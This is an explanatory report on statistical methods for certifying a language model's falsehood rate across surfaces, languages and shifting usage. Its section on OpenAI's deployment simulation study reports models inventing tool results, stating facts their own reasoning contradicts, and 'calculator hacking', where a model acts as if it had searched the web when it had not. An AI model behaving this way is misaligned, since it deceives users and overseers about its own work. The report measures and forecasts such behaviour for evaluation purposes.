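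To limit lucky passes, a certifier can require 95% confidence, meaning that a model whose true falsehood rate is exactly 2% should pass no more than 5% of the time. The test that needs the fewest answers allows no false ones. If the true rate is 2%, n independent answers are all free of falsehoods with probability 0.98ⁿ. That is 5.03% for 148 answers and 4.93% for 149, so the certifier needs 149.

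*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) approximates the 95% upper bound on the failure rate as 3/n after n runs without a failure. The required sample therefore grows quickly as the limit shrinks. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate of severe medical errors is at most 0.1% would take 2,995 answers without one.

The 95% describes the test and is not the probability that the model's true falsehood rate is below the limit. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives the same warning about this bound, which it derives for false alarms by AI-text detectors.

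Four surfaces and 50 languages make 200 strata, so testing every stratum takes at least 29,800 answers in total. This assumes the answers are independent. If several come from the same conversation, the design effect raises the number.

Most good models would fail this test. A model with a true rate of 1%, half the limit, would give 149 answers without a falsehood only 22% of the time (0.99¹⁴⁹). It would pass on all four surfaces 0.25% of the time, and its chance of passing in all 200 strata is practically zero.

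Grader errors do as much damage. If the grader wrongly marks 1% of true answers as false, a model that never states a falsehood also passes only 22% of the time. The certifier would need people to recheck every answer the grader marked false.

Certificates this strict already exist for narrower tasks. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tests language models on inputs of 262,140 tokens, each holding about 43,700 events. An input passes only if the model reads every event correctly. Errors within one input may be related, so the test counts whole inputs rather than treating each error as separate evidence. If 299 inputs all pass, at least 99% of inputs pass with 95% confidence, but a single failure lowers that bound to 98.4%. Reaching the 99% bound with one failure takes 473 inputs, which was the size of a follow-up sample.

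### Allowing some false answers

A falsehood certifier can do the same. With a larger sample, it can allow some false answers and still keep the chance of passing a surface with a 2% falsehood rate at or below 5%.

| Answers checked per surface | False answers allowed | Chance that a surface at 1% passes | Chance that four such surfaces all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 22% | 0.25% |
| 236 | 1 | 32% | 1% |
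| 523 | 5 | 58% | 11% |
| 969 | 12 | 82% | 45% |
| 1,567 | 22 | 95% | 82% |

With 1,567 answers per surface, or 6,268 in total, a model with a 1% falsehood rate on every surface is usually certified. Doing the same for 200 strata would take more than 3,000 answers in each, or over 600,000 in total, far more than people could check by hand.

A looser limit takes far fewer answers to test. To show that a stratum's rate is below 5%, the certifier can check 181 answers and allow four false ones, and a stratum with a true rate of 1% will pass 96% of the time. The 2% limit needs about nine times as many answers for a similar chance of passing. This is the main practical argument for combining a strict limit on the average with a looser cap on each stratum, because answers from every stratum can be used to test the average.

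Certifying a model close to the threshold takes many answers under any rule. The invented model's true average is 1.9%, so it meets a requirement that the average be below 2%. But with 2,000 answers sampled in proportion to use, the certifier would refuse it more than nine times in ten. The model would need about 50,000 answers for an even chance of passing. A developer that wants a 2% certificate should therefore aim for a rate nearer 1%.

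The certifier also has to fix the sample size in advance. Suppose it checks 149 answers, finds one false and extends the sample to 236, where one false answer is allowed. A model with a falsehood rate of exactly 2% then has two chances to pass, so it passes 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. To stop or continue depending on the results, the certifier needs a sequential method, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* points out.

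Repeated attempts cause the same problem. A developer that submitted a model with a falsehood rate of exactly 2% to 14 separate tests of 149 answers each would have an even chance of passing at least one. The certificate should therefore state how many times the model was tested.

### When many tests need a correction

The more strata a certifier tests, the more likely it is that at least one bad stratum passes by luck. Whether the certifier has to correct for this depends on the pass rule.

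If every stratum has to pass, no correction for multiple testing is necessary. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proved this for buyers who inspect a sample of goods before accepting them. In one of his examples, upholstery fabric has to meet standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. The buyer tests each at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test, a procedure now known as an intersection-union test.

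If the fabric is unacceptable, at least one property falls short of its standard. The buyer accepts the fabric only if that property passes its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time, and the other tests can only make acceptance less likely. The risk of accepting unacceptable fabric comes close to 5% when one property just misses its standard and the rest are excellent. The equivalent in a falsehood test is a model with a falsehood rate of 2% through the API and near zero on the other three surfaces. If the rate were 2% on all four surfaces and the tests were independent, the chance of certifying the model would be about 0.0006%.

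The same reasoning covers an average with a cap, since the model must meet every condition. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) applies it to software experiments that must show a change does no harm on any of several metrics.

Because the overall risk is often far below 5%, a certifier might relax the individual tests. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions this as a way to make up for the low chance of passing them all. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejects relaxed tests for drugs that have to improve two symptoms. Its *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) explains that a trial with an 80% chance of success on each of two independent measures has only a 64% chance of succeeding on both. The agency instead recommends a larger trial, with about a 90% chance on each.

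The FDA's position suits a falsehood certificate better. If the certifier tested each surface at the 10% level, a surface could pass with 114 answers and no falsehoods, instead of 149. But API customers care about the result for the API, and an API with a 2% falsehood rate would pass that test 10% of the time.

A published list does need a correction, because one lucky result is enough to put a bad stratum on it. Suppose all four surfaces are at exactly 2% and the certifier checks 149 answers on each. Each surface has a 4.9% chance of passing, so there is an 18% chance that at least one gets onto the list. With 200 such strata, about ten would pass.

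The Bonferroni method divides the 5% by the number of tests, which limits the chance of listing even one bad stratum to at most 5%. With four surfaces, each test gets 1.25%, and the sample needed to pass with no false answers rises from 149 to 217 per surface. With 200 strata, each test gets 0.025%, and the sample rises to 411 per stratum, or 82,200 answers in total.

The Holm procedure gives the same guarantee but lists more strata. The certifier ranks the strata from the strongest evidence to the weakest. It compares the strongest with 5% divided by the number of strata, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Once the strongest stratum has rightly passed, at most three of four can still be bad, so dividing by three is enough. In this invented example, the certifier has checked 1,000 answers in each language:

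| Language | False answers | Chance of so few at a true rate of 2% | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7 | 0.07% | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| French | 9 | 0.47% | 1.25% | 1.67% |
| Hindi | 11 | 2.04% | 1.25% | 2.50% |
| Turkish | 12 | 3.76% | 1.25% | 5.00% |

Bonferroni lists only Spanish and French, while Holm lists all four. If Hindi had also had 12 false answers, its 3.76% would have been above the 2.50% limit, and Holm would have stopped there without listing Hindi or Turkish.

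Some statisticians would not correct for multiple tests. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that a test of a single claim does not become less reliable because the researcher also tested other claims. This is true for a Turkish bank that only ever wanted the Turkish result. If the model's true falsehood rate in Turkish were 2%, its chance of passing the Turkish test would be at most 5%, however many other languages the certifier tested. But a developer can see all the results before choosing which to advertise, and "certified in 30 languages" is a claim about all 30 at once.

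The Bonferroni correction can also leave the list nearly empty. Suppose 180 of the 200 strata are good, with a falsehood rate of 1%, and 20 are bad, with a rate of 2%. An uncorrected test with 149 answers per stratum would list about 40 good strata and one bad one. The corrected test, with 411 answers per stratum, would list about three good strata and almost certainly no bad ones. The certifier would need about 3,000 answers per stratum for the corrected list to include 80% of the good strata. If it can't collect that many, it could publish an uncorrected list with a warning that up to ten entries, on average, could be there by luck.

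### Oversampling and weighting back

A certifier that can't check thousands of answers in every stratum can oversample the small or risky strata and then reweight the results, as in the earlier example with 1,000 answers from each surface.

Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, did this with machine translations of Buddhist scripture from Pali. Three language models each translated 15,493 passages, giving 46,479 translations. Metzger ranked these by an automatic risk score, took the riskiest 500, and sampled 500 from each of five other bands. A panel of three other language models judged each sampled translation using a published English version.

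| Risk band | Translations | Sampled | Share with a major error | Estimated major errors in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 500 | 500 | 500 | 28.0% | 140 |
| Rest of the riskiest fifth | 8,796 | 500 | 4.6% | 405 |
| Second fifth | 9,296 | 500 | 3.4% | 316 |
| Third fifth | 9,296 | 500 | 1.4% | 130 |
| Fourth fifth | 9,296 | 500 | 2.2% | 205 |
| Least risky fifth | 9,295 | 500 | 1.8% | 167 |
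| All | 46,479 | 3,000 | 6.9% | 1,363 |

The panel found major errors in 207 of the 3,000 sampled translations, or 6.9%. That is more than double the estimated rate for the whole collection, because each sampled translation from the riskiest band represents only itself, while each one from the least risky band represents about 19. The weighted estimate is 1,363 major errors in 46,479 translations, or 2.9%, with a 95% interval from 2.3% to 3.5%.

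Oversampling provided much more information about the worst translations. It found 140 major errors among the riskiest 500, whereas a simple random sample of 3,000 would have included about 32 of those translations and found about nine major errors. Oversampling did not make Metzger's overall figure more precise, since the random sample would have given an interval of about the same width.

The weights can't correct errors in the labels or gaps in the frame. The 2.9% depends on language models' judgements. Metzger, who has training in Pali, labelled 500 translations as a check, but chose mostly difficult cases, so they can't be used to estimate what the panel's overall rate should have been. The rate also excludes about 41% of the passages, which Metzger had filtered out mainly because they were very short or lacked a complete English match.

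### Dividing the sample by stakes

A certifier that reports a stakes-weighted rate can calculate how to divide its sample. An extra answer reduces the margin of error most in a stratum that has a lot of weight and whose answers vary a lot between true and false. The best division, a version of what survey statisticians call Neyman allocation, is:

answers to check in a stratum ∝ share of answers × stakes weight × √(falsehood rate × (1 − falsehood rate))

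The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". The table divides 2,000 answers for the invented model, using the stakes weights of 1, 1, 2 and 20 from the earlier example.

| Surface | Share × stakes weight | √(rate × (1 − rate)) | Product | Answers to check | Answers in proportion to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | 0.60 | 0.099 | 0.060 | 393 | 1,200 |
| Developer API | 0.25 | 0.196 | 0.049 | 323 | 500 |
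| Enterprise assistants | 0.20 | 0.122 | 0.024 | 160 | 200 |
| Medical and legal products | 1.00 | 0.171 | 0.171 | 1,124 | 100 |

More than half of the checking goes to products with 5% of the traffic. This allocation cuts the margin of error on the stakes-weighted rate from 1.7 percentage points to about 0.65, and a proportional sample would need about 13,000 answers to match that. The margin on the volume-weighted rate rises from 0.6 points to 0.8, so a certifier that reports both rates may want an allocation between this one and a proportional one. If some answers cost more to check, the certifier should divide each product's share of the sample by the square root of its cost per answer. If medical answers cost four times as much to check, for example, their sample would be halved relative to the other products.

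The formula uses the falsehood rates, which the certifier doesn't know before it samples. It could guess them from an automatic grader's scores or measure them in a small pilot. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches by replaying existing sets of human judgements. Unequal sampling gave more accurate estimates on some sets, but less accurate ones on others when the automatic scores were confident and the human judgements varied.

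Using a pilot to divide the sample among strata improved the estimates for 17 of 19 question-answering systems. But when Liu and colleagues pooled the pilot answers with the rest, their 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. A certificate based on such an interval would pass bad models more often than its stated error rate. The certifier should leave the pilot answers out of the final estimate and set a minimum sample for every stratum, in case a low guess for that stratum was wrong.

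### Borrowing from other strata

Some strata will never supply 149 eligible answers, and even several hundred may be too few to certify a stratum. With 500 labelled requests per language, *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* could certify a 5% error limit for the model gpt-6-luna in at most 18% of the combinations of language and data split.

A hierarchical model offers a way around this. It assumes that the rates of related strata come from a common distribution, and it estimates that distribution from all of them together. Each stratum's estimate is then a compromise between its own answers and the group's average, and the fewer answers it has, the closer it moves to the average. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. In the simplest version, the group's results act like extra answers:

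borrowed estimate = (own false answers + borrowed false answers) ÷ (own answers + borrowed answers)

Suppose the estimate for Icelandic counts the results for other languages as 500 answers, six of them false. If 2 of 50 Icelandic answers are false, Icelandic's own rate is 4%, but the combined estimate is 8 ÷ 550, or 1.5%.

Researchers have begun to apply such models to language models. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), the estimate for each subject draws on results from related subjects in the same field, and the operational profile sets the weights for combining the estimates. The method represents uncertainty about the starting assumptions as a range instead of a single figure. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues at the US National Institute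 of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied a related kind of model to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST reports in *New Report* that the method often gave narrower intervals than simpler ones. It needs more assumptions, however, and an evaluator can check only some of them.

Those assumptions make a borrowed estimate a weak basis for a certificate. Suppose the certifier has only 24 Icelandic answers, and none is false. On their own, they show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 11.7%. Combined with the borrowed 500, they give a 95% probability that the rate is below 2%, so Icelandic passes, mostly because other languages have low rates. But a language with a true rate of 4% would produce 24 answers without a falsehood 38% of the time, and would pass the direct test of 149 answers only 0.2% of the time.

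Making the borrowed test stricter doesn't solve the problem. Kopp‐Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, concluded that borrowing typically can't raise a trial's chance of success if the limit on false positives is strict. The planners of TIGRIS, a sepsis trial that borrows from an earlier one, acknowledge this in *Bayesian methods*. To improve the chance of detecting a benefit, they allowed more than the usual 5% risk of finding a benefit that doesn't exist. In the Icelandic example, a certifier that insisted on the 5% limit would again have to ask for 149 answers without a falsehood.

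Regulators allow borrowing in some cases. The FDA's draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026) covers borrowing from earlier trials and between populations within one trial. According to Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, a company has to justify what it borrows and work out in advance how its design would perform.

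That justification would be harder to give for languages. There is usually a biological reason to expect a drug to work similarly in different groups of patients, but studies disagree about whether languages with little text have higher falsehood rates, so nobody can yet say which languages' results should be used to estimate the rate for Icelandic. Estimates made this way are still useful for deciding which small languages to sample more heavily next time. If the certifier publishes them, it should label them as estimates and leave those languages uncertified.

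## Updating the population as usage changes

A certified falsehood rate can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. Suppose that a year after the hypothetical model is certified, the developer API has grown from 25% to 35% of answers and consumer chat has shrunk from 60% to 50%. Even if the falsehood rate on each surface stays the same, the overall rate rises from 1.9% to 2.2%, and the model would fail the test it passed a year earlier.

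Shifts of this size are realistic, since the share of ChatGPT messages that seek information rose by ten percentage points between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The certifier can respond by re-baselining, or replacing the population or weights behind the certificate. Re-baselining too rarely leaves the certificate describing past usage, while doing it often makes it hard for readers to tell whether the model itself is improving.

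### Separating the mix from the model

In practice the model and the usage mix usually change together. Suppose the developer also releases an update that cuts the falsehood rate on every surface by a tenth, so that chat falls to 0.9%, the API to 3.6%, enterprise assistants to 1.35% and the medical and legal products to 2.7%. Under the new mix, the overall rate is 1.98%, up from 1.90%, so a newspaper could report that the model had got worse although it had improved on every surface.

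Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a method in 1955 for splitting a difference like this one. She developed it for questions such as how much of the gap between two populations' death rates comes from their ages. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out her formula. Applied to falsehood rates, it has two parts:

mix effect = sum over all strata of (average of old and new rates × change in share)

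model effect = sum over all strata of (average of old and new shares × change in rate)

| Surface (invented example) | Change in share | Average rate | Mix effect (points) | Change in rate (points) | Average share | Model effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | −10 points | 0.95% | −0.095 | −0.10 | 55% | −0.055 |
| Developer API | +10 points | 3.80% | +0.380 | −0.40 | 30% | −0.120 |
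| Enterprise assistants | 0 | 1.43% | 0 | −0.15 | 10% | −0.015 |
| Medical and legal products | 0 | 2.85% | 0 | −0.30 | 5% | −0.015 |
| Total | | | +0.285 | | | −0.205 |

The change in usage added 0.285 percentage points to the rate and the better model removed 0.205, which leaves the rise of 0.08.

Kitagawa used averages because the order of the calculation affects the result, and neither order is more correct. If the certifier changes the mix first, the mix effect is +0.30 and the model effect is −0.22. If the certifier changes the model first, the mix effect is +0.27 and the model effect is −0.19. She also had a three-part version, which would give +0.30 for the mix, −0.19 for the model and −0.03 for the two changing together.

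Under the old usage mix, the updated model's falsehood rate would be 1.71%. A certifier that never revised the mix would publish that figure, and the model would seem to pass easily.

Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the method needs only rates and shares, so nobody has to disclose individual records. Anyone could do the calculation for two certificates if both listed the share and rate for every surface.

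The "model effect" can include changes that have nothing to do with the model, because the formula detects only shifts between the chosen strata. Suppose that in the invented API, the full-size model with search (1.5% false) falls from 40% to 30% of answers, while the small model (9.0% false) rises from 20% to 30%. The API's rate rises from 4.0% to 4.75% and the overall rate from 1.90% to 2.09%. If the certifier stratifies only by surface, the formula wrongly attributes the whole rise to the model effect. The certifier could divide the API more finely, but no set of strata will capture every change in what people ask. The certifier can rule out the remaining changes by giving the old and new models the same questions.

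### OpenAI's deployment simulation study

A new model has no users before its release, so the questions have to come from conversations with its predecessor. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation and used it in its GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 system cards. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested how well it forecasts a model's behaviour.

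As in the system cards, the new model rewrote answers in a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations. A GPT-5 model then graded them for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or invented tool results. After release, the same grader labelled the answers the new model gave to users, and the researchers compared the misbehaviour rates in the two sets of answers.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, around 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and the rest with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It included only the slower "Thinking" models and only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex. A simulation with those limits would miss the surface with the highest falsehood rate in the invented example.

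None of the 20 categories directly measures factual error. The closest, "fabricated facts", covers answers that present something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates that it isn't. An answer that gives the wrong year for a battle would not count if nothing in the model's reasoning indicated that the year was wrong. This category applied to 0.322% of GPT-5.4's answers, but the model's falsehood rate could be many times higher.

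OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. Some forecasts were much worse. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2, 21 times as many. For fabricated facts, the real rate was 2.5 times the forecast of 127 per 100,000.

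A much simpler forecast is that the new model will behave like the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in only 11 of the 20 categories and was not better overall. It did better where behaviour had changed a lot, and was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had risen or fallen by a factor of at least 1.5. That favours using the simulation after a major update, although a certifier can't know beforehand which rates will change.

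Williams and colleagues froze the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, which makes them more convincing than the forecasts for earlier models, all made in hindsight. But they had improved the simulator after GPT-5.4's release, so the forecasts were not quite made in advance. They also found and corrected two errors in their baselines after seeing the outcomes. One baseline had listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better by comparison.

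### Outdated conversations and unrealistic tests

A forecast can be wrong because the old conversations no longer resemble what users ask, or because the test set-up differs from the real product. The researchers separated the two by simulating GPT-5.4 twice, once on conversations with GPT-5.2 and once on conversations with GPT-5.4 itself:

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| Simulation on GPT-5.2 conversations against simulation on GPT-5.4 conversations | The conversations |
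| Simulation on GPT-5.4 conversations against GPT-5.4's real answers | The test environment |
| Simulation on GPT-5.2 conversations against GPT-5.4's real answers | Both |

The test environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect test environment, the worst remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The GPT-5.2 conversations dated from 11 December to 31 January and the GPT-5.4 conversations dated from 12 to 26 March, so the outdated traffic was only weeks or months old.

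Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of much older conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. Age probably accounts for only part of the difference, because WildChat's contributors got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their conversations and may have been unlike ordinary customers. An outside certifier with no access to a developer's logs could still use such a collection for a rough forecast.

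Misbehaviour rates also changed while a single model was in service, and in the median category they varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. OpenAI updated its standard instructions and made other adjustments during those weeks, so changes in usage may not explain all of the variation. The finding still counts against treating a model's rate as fixed until the next release.

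The researchers sampled from a long period and concluded that the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts. A long window, however, averages over seasons. For a falsehood certificate, one compromise would be to draw the questions from recent weeks but calculate each surface's share of traffic from a full year.

Agents are the hardest to simulate, because their work depends on files and websites that have since changed. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using a copy of the original code and records of past responses. A judge model, given a real and a simulated session, mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the code and records, the rate was 11.6%. OpenAI later repeated the test for GPT-5.6 Sol with a newer judge,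 which chose the simulated session 42% of the time. An outside certifier would need the developer's help to run this test, because it requires the customers' files.

True answers change over time, which creates another problem for a falsehood test. Suppose someone asked in December who led a country, and a new leader took office in February. If the new model is tested on that question in March and names the December leader, its answer is false for current users, even though it was true when the question was asked. The certifier should give the model the new date, judge the answer by that date, and drop questions that no longer make sense, such as one about tonight's weather.

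The simulation also covers only one answer at a time, and it can't show what people will ask once a model can do something new. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that forecasts would remain accurate after such a step change.

A certifier could still use the method to grant a provisional certificate at launch. If forecasts of falsehood rates were off by up to a factor of 1.5, a forecast of 1.5% would mean a true rate between 1.0% and 2.25%, and only a forecast below about 1.33% would support a 2% certificate. Half of the study's forecasts were off by more than that factor, so a cautious certifier would want a lower forecast. But OpenAI found the larger errors on disallowed content mostly in rare categories, and falsehoods are common, so falsehood forecasts might be more accurate, though nobody has published a test of this.

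### Fixed, current and chained weights

Statistical offices that measure inflation also have to deal with changing habits. A consumer price index tracks the cost of a basket of goods that represents what households buy. If the basket stays fixed, the index changes only when prices do, but after some years the basket includes goods that few people buy and leaves out new ones. Average household spending always reflects current habits, but it rises when people switch to more expensive goods, even if no price has changed. A chained index updates the basket regularly, measures the price change between consecutive periods with a basket that represents both, and links these changes into one series.

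A certifier has the same three options. The table covers another year for the invented model. In that year, the API grows to 45% of answers and its falsehood rate falls to 3.0%, while chat shrinks to 40% and the other falsehood rates stay the same. The chained figure starts at 1.90% and adds each year's model effect from Kitagawa's formula.

| Year | Chat share | API share | API rate | Current mix | Fixed first-year mix | Chained |
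|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 25% | 4.0% | 1.90% | 1.90% | 1.90% |
| 2 | 50% | 35% | 3.6% | 1.98% | 1.71% | 1.70% |
| 3 | 40% | 45% | 3.0% | 1.98% | 1.56% | 1.46% |

With current weights, the model seems to have made no progress between the second and third years, although its API answers became much more reliable. Fixed weights show the progress but understate it, because they count the API as a quarter of use when it is nearly half. The chained figure weights the API's improvement by the API's share of use at the time.

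Only the current mix gives the rate that users face now, so the certifier should compare that rate with the 2% threshold. The chained figure helps show whether the developer is improving the model, but it is not the falsehood rate of any actual set of answers, so it would be wrong to call the model "1.46% false" in the third year. A fixed mix is easier to explain than a chained one and works well for a few years. The reference mix used to compare developers also has to stay fixed for a period, or their rates would change for reasons unrelated to their models.

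Chaining can give the wrong rate when changes reverse. Suppose an update cuts the API's rate from 4.0% to 3.0% while usage moves from the first-year mix to the second-year one. The next year, the developer withdraws the update and usage returns to the first-year mix, so the true rate is 1.90% again. If the certifier weights each link by the earlier year's mix, the first link is −0.25 points (25% of 1.0) and the second is +0.35 (35% of 1.0), and the series ends at 2.00%. With Kitagawa's averages the links are −0.30 and +0.30, and the series returns to 1.90%. Longer cycles can leave some drift even with averages, so the certifier should occasionally check the chained series against a direct comparison of the first and latest years.

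### The plug-in hybrid "utility factor"

European car regulators have had to correct a certified figure because its assumed usage mix was wrong. A plug-in hybrid can run on a mains-charged battery or a combustion engine. Its official carbon dioxide emissions depend on the "utility factor", the share of its distance that regulators assume it covers on electricity. Electric and engine driving are in effect two strata, weighted by the utility factor.

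Suppose a hybrid emits 150 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on its engine and none on electricity. With a utility factor of 80%, its official figure is 30 grams. If its owners rarely charge it and drive only 30% of the distance on electricity, the real figure is 105 grams, three and a half times as high, even if both laboratory measurements are accurate.

According to newmobility.news' *T&E* (2025), the campaign group Transport & Environment found that the real emissions of 806,000 plug-in hybrids were 4.9 times the official figures in 2023, up from 3.5 times in 2021. The group wants stricter rules, but its data came from the European Environment Agency, which collects readings from fuel meters inside the cars. It attributed the gap mainly to over-optimistic utility factors, the assumed shares of distance driven on electricity.

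The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) acknowledged a significant difference between real and official emissions and set out a two-step correction. The Commission would first set new factors from the data available, then revise them using data from the cars' own fuel meters. The formula for the factor divides a car's electric range by a "reference distance", so a longer distance means a lower assumed share of electric driving. A 2022 briefing by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, gives the distances under successive emission standards as 800 km for the old rule, 2,200 km for the first correction and 4,260 km for the second. For a hybrid with an 80 km range, the ratio of range to reference distance falls from 10% to less than 2%.

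The second correction was due on 29 November 2026. The Commission has proposed postponing it until 1 January 2030 for hybrids with an electric range of at least 80 km, according to Fakti.bg's *EU postpones stricter CO2 rules for plug-in hybrids*. The Commission argued that manufacturers needed short-term flexibility to invest in longer-range hybrids, and Germany's car industry association welcomed the delay. Member states and the European Parliament can still object. From 2030, the Commission intends to update the factors regularly using real driving data.

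The utility factor shows how a certifier could get weights wrong. The assumption about behaviour entered the official figure before anyone had much data, and correcting it has taken years. Delay also benefits manufacturers, because the old factor stays in force until regulators replace it. To avoid this, a falsehood certificate could expire on a set date unless the certifier renews it with new usage data. A developer that wanted to keep its certificate would then have a reason to supply the data on time.

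Manufacturers could also influence the factor, since it depends on a car's electric range and not on how often its owner charges it. Fitting a larger battery lowers the official emissions even if the owner never plugs the car in. Similarly, if a certifier assumed that customers use web search whenever a developer offers it, the developer could improve its certified rate by adding a search option that hardly anyone switches on. Transport & Environment (2025) recommends separate correction factors for each manufacturer and regular corrections from real-world data. For language models, this would mean measuring how each developer's customers use its products.

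### What should trigger a renewal

A certifier could renew a certificate on a fixed date, or when something changes:

| Trigger | Changes it catches | Changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A set date, such as once a year | Slow drift of every kind, including drift within a surface | Anything sudden between dates |
| A shift in the mix beyond a set size | Growth of a surface with a high falsehood rate | New kinds of question within a surface |
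| A new surface | A product with no falsehood rate on record | Changes to existing products |
| A new model version | Changes in the model | Changes in usage |

For the mix, the certifier can calculate how large a shift would matter. The size of a shift is the share of answers that has moved between strata, which is 10 points in the example at the start of this section. The worst case is that all of it moves from the stratum with the lowest falsehood rate to the one with the highest. The largest safe shift is therefore:

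largest safe shift = (threshold − overall rate) ÷ (highest stratum rate − lowest stratum rate)

For the invented model, the shift in usage that could bring the overall rate to the limit is (2.0 − 1.9) ÷ (4.0 − 1.0), or 3.3 points, so even slight growth in API use could take the model over. A model with an overall rate of 1.0% and strata between 0.5% and 2.5% could stay within the limit after a shift of 50 points. A single trigger for every model, such as 5 points, would be too loose for the first model and needlessly strict for the second. Since the overall rate is an estimate, the certifier should use the upper end of its confidence interval in the formula.

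The certifier can also recalculate the overall rate each month from the latest usage shares and the existing falsehood rate for each stratum. This requires only message counts from the developer, and no new answers need to be checked. It would have shown the invented model crossing 2% as soon as the API's share grew by 3.3 percentage points. Because monthly shares vary with holidays and tax deadlines, the certifier should act on an average over several months unless the change is very large.

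Recalculating doesn't show whether the rates within each stratum are still right. To find out, the certifier needs to check new answers, and the weekly variation in OpenAI's study suggests checking at least a small sample during the year.

A new surface needs its own rule because it has no measured falsehood rate and no share in the old mix. Suppose the developer launches an agent for office work that soon produces 4% of all answers, and 8% of its answers contain a falsehood. The overall rate rises from 1.90% to 2.14%, but a certifier using the old mix would still report 1.90%. The certifier should treat the new product as uncertified from its first day and re-baseline once it reaches a set share, such as 1% of answers. Conversations from before the launch are little help because none of them involve the product.

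A new model version seems the simplest trigger for updating the population, but developers also change models without renaming them. OpenAI notes that it continually revises its models, and that its comparison scores for earlier models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those published at launch. The developer would therefore have to notify the certifier of every change to a deployed model, its standard instructions or its default settings.

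A paired comparison can check each change with fewer answers than a full test. The certifier gives the certified version and the changed version the same 1,000 questions and looks at those that only one of them gets wrong. Suppose only the certified version is wrong on 7 questions and only the changed version is wrong on 20. If the two were equally accurate, the changed version would be wrong on 20 or more of those 27 questions only about 1% of the time, so the certifier should order a full test. It should always compare with the version it certified, because a series of updates could each make the model slightly worse without any single step being large enough to notice.

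### Gaming the updates

A developer benefits from updating the population when usage has shifted towards the surfaces where its model is more accurate, and from delaying the update when usage has shifted away from them. In the invented example, the developer would prefer to keep the first-year mix because it gives a falsehood rate of 1.71%, compared with 1.98% for the current mix. The certifier should therefore publish a rule in advance for when to update, and follow it whether the update would raise or lower the rate.

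Developers can also change the mix temporarily. Suppose the invented model has the second-year mix and its original falsehood rates, so that 22 of every 1,000 answers are false. In the month when the certifier measures usage, the developer raises the limit on free chat, which adds 500 chat answers for every existing 1,000 answers. Five of the extra answers are false. The rate is now 27 in 1,500, or 1.8%, and the model passes. If the certifier uses the whole year's traffic instead, the rate is about 2.15%, close to the original 2.2%.

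A developer can avoid a renewal trigger based on the size of a shift by making the shift in smaller steps. If the rule is five points since the last quarter, the API's share could grow by four points every quarter and gain 16 points in a year without a renewal, which would add 0.48 points to the invented model's falsehood rate. Measuring each shift from the usage mix on which the certificate is based prevents this.

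If replayed conversations come only from users who share their data for model improvement, as in OpenAI's study, a developer could train its next model on the same conversations that the certifier later replays. The model might then do better on those questions than on new ones. To prevent this, the developer would have to set aside a random part of the conversations before training, and the certifier would need to verify that it had.

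### Comparing results across an update

Each re-baselining breaks the series of published rates, but the certifier can measure the break by calculating the rate for the same date under both the old and new usage mixes. For the invented model in the second year, the certifier would publish 1.71% under the old mix and 1.98% under the new one. Readers could then see that the new weights add 0.27 points.

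The same applies to other parts of the test. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI merged its evaluations for hateful content and harassment because they overlapped, so it no longer has separate results for the two categories. It also changed its simulator so much after the GPT-5.5 system card that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against that model's real behaviour, and it promised to prioritise such checks in future cards. A certifier should finish checking its existing forecasts with the old procedure before adopting a new one.

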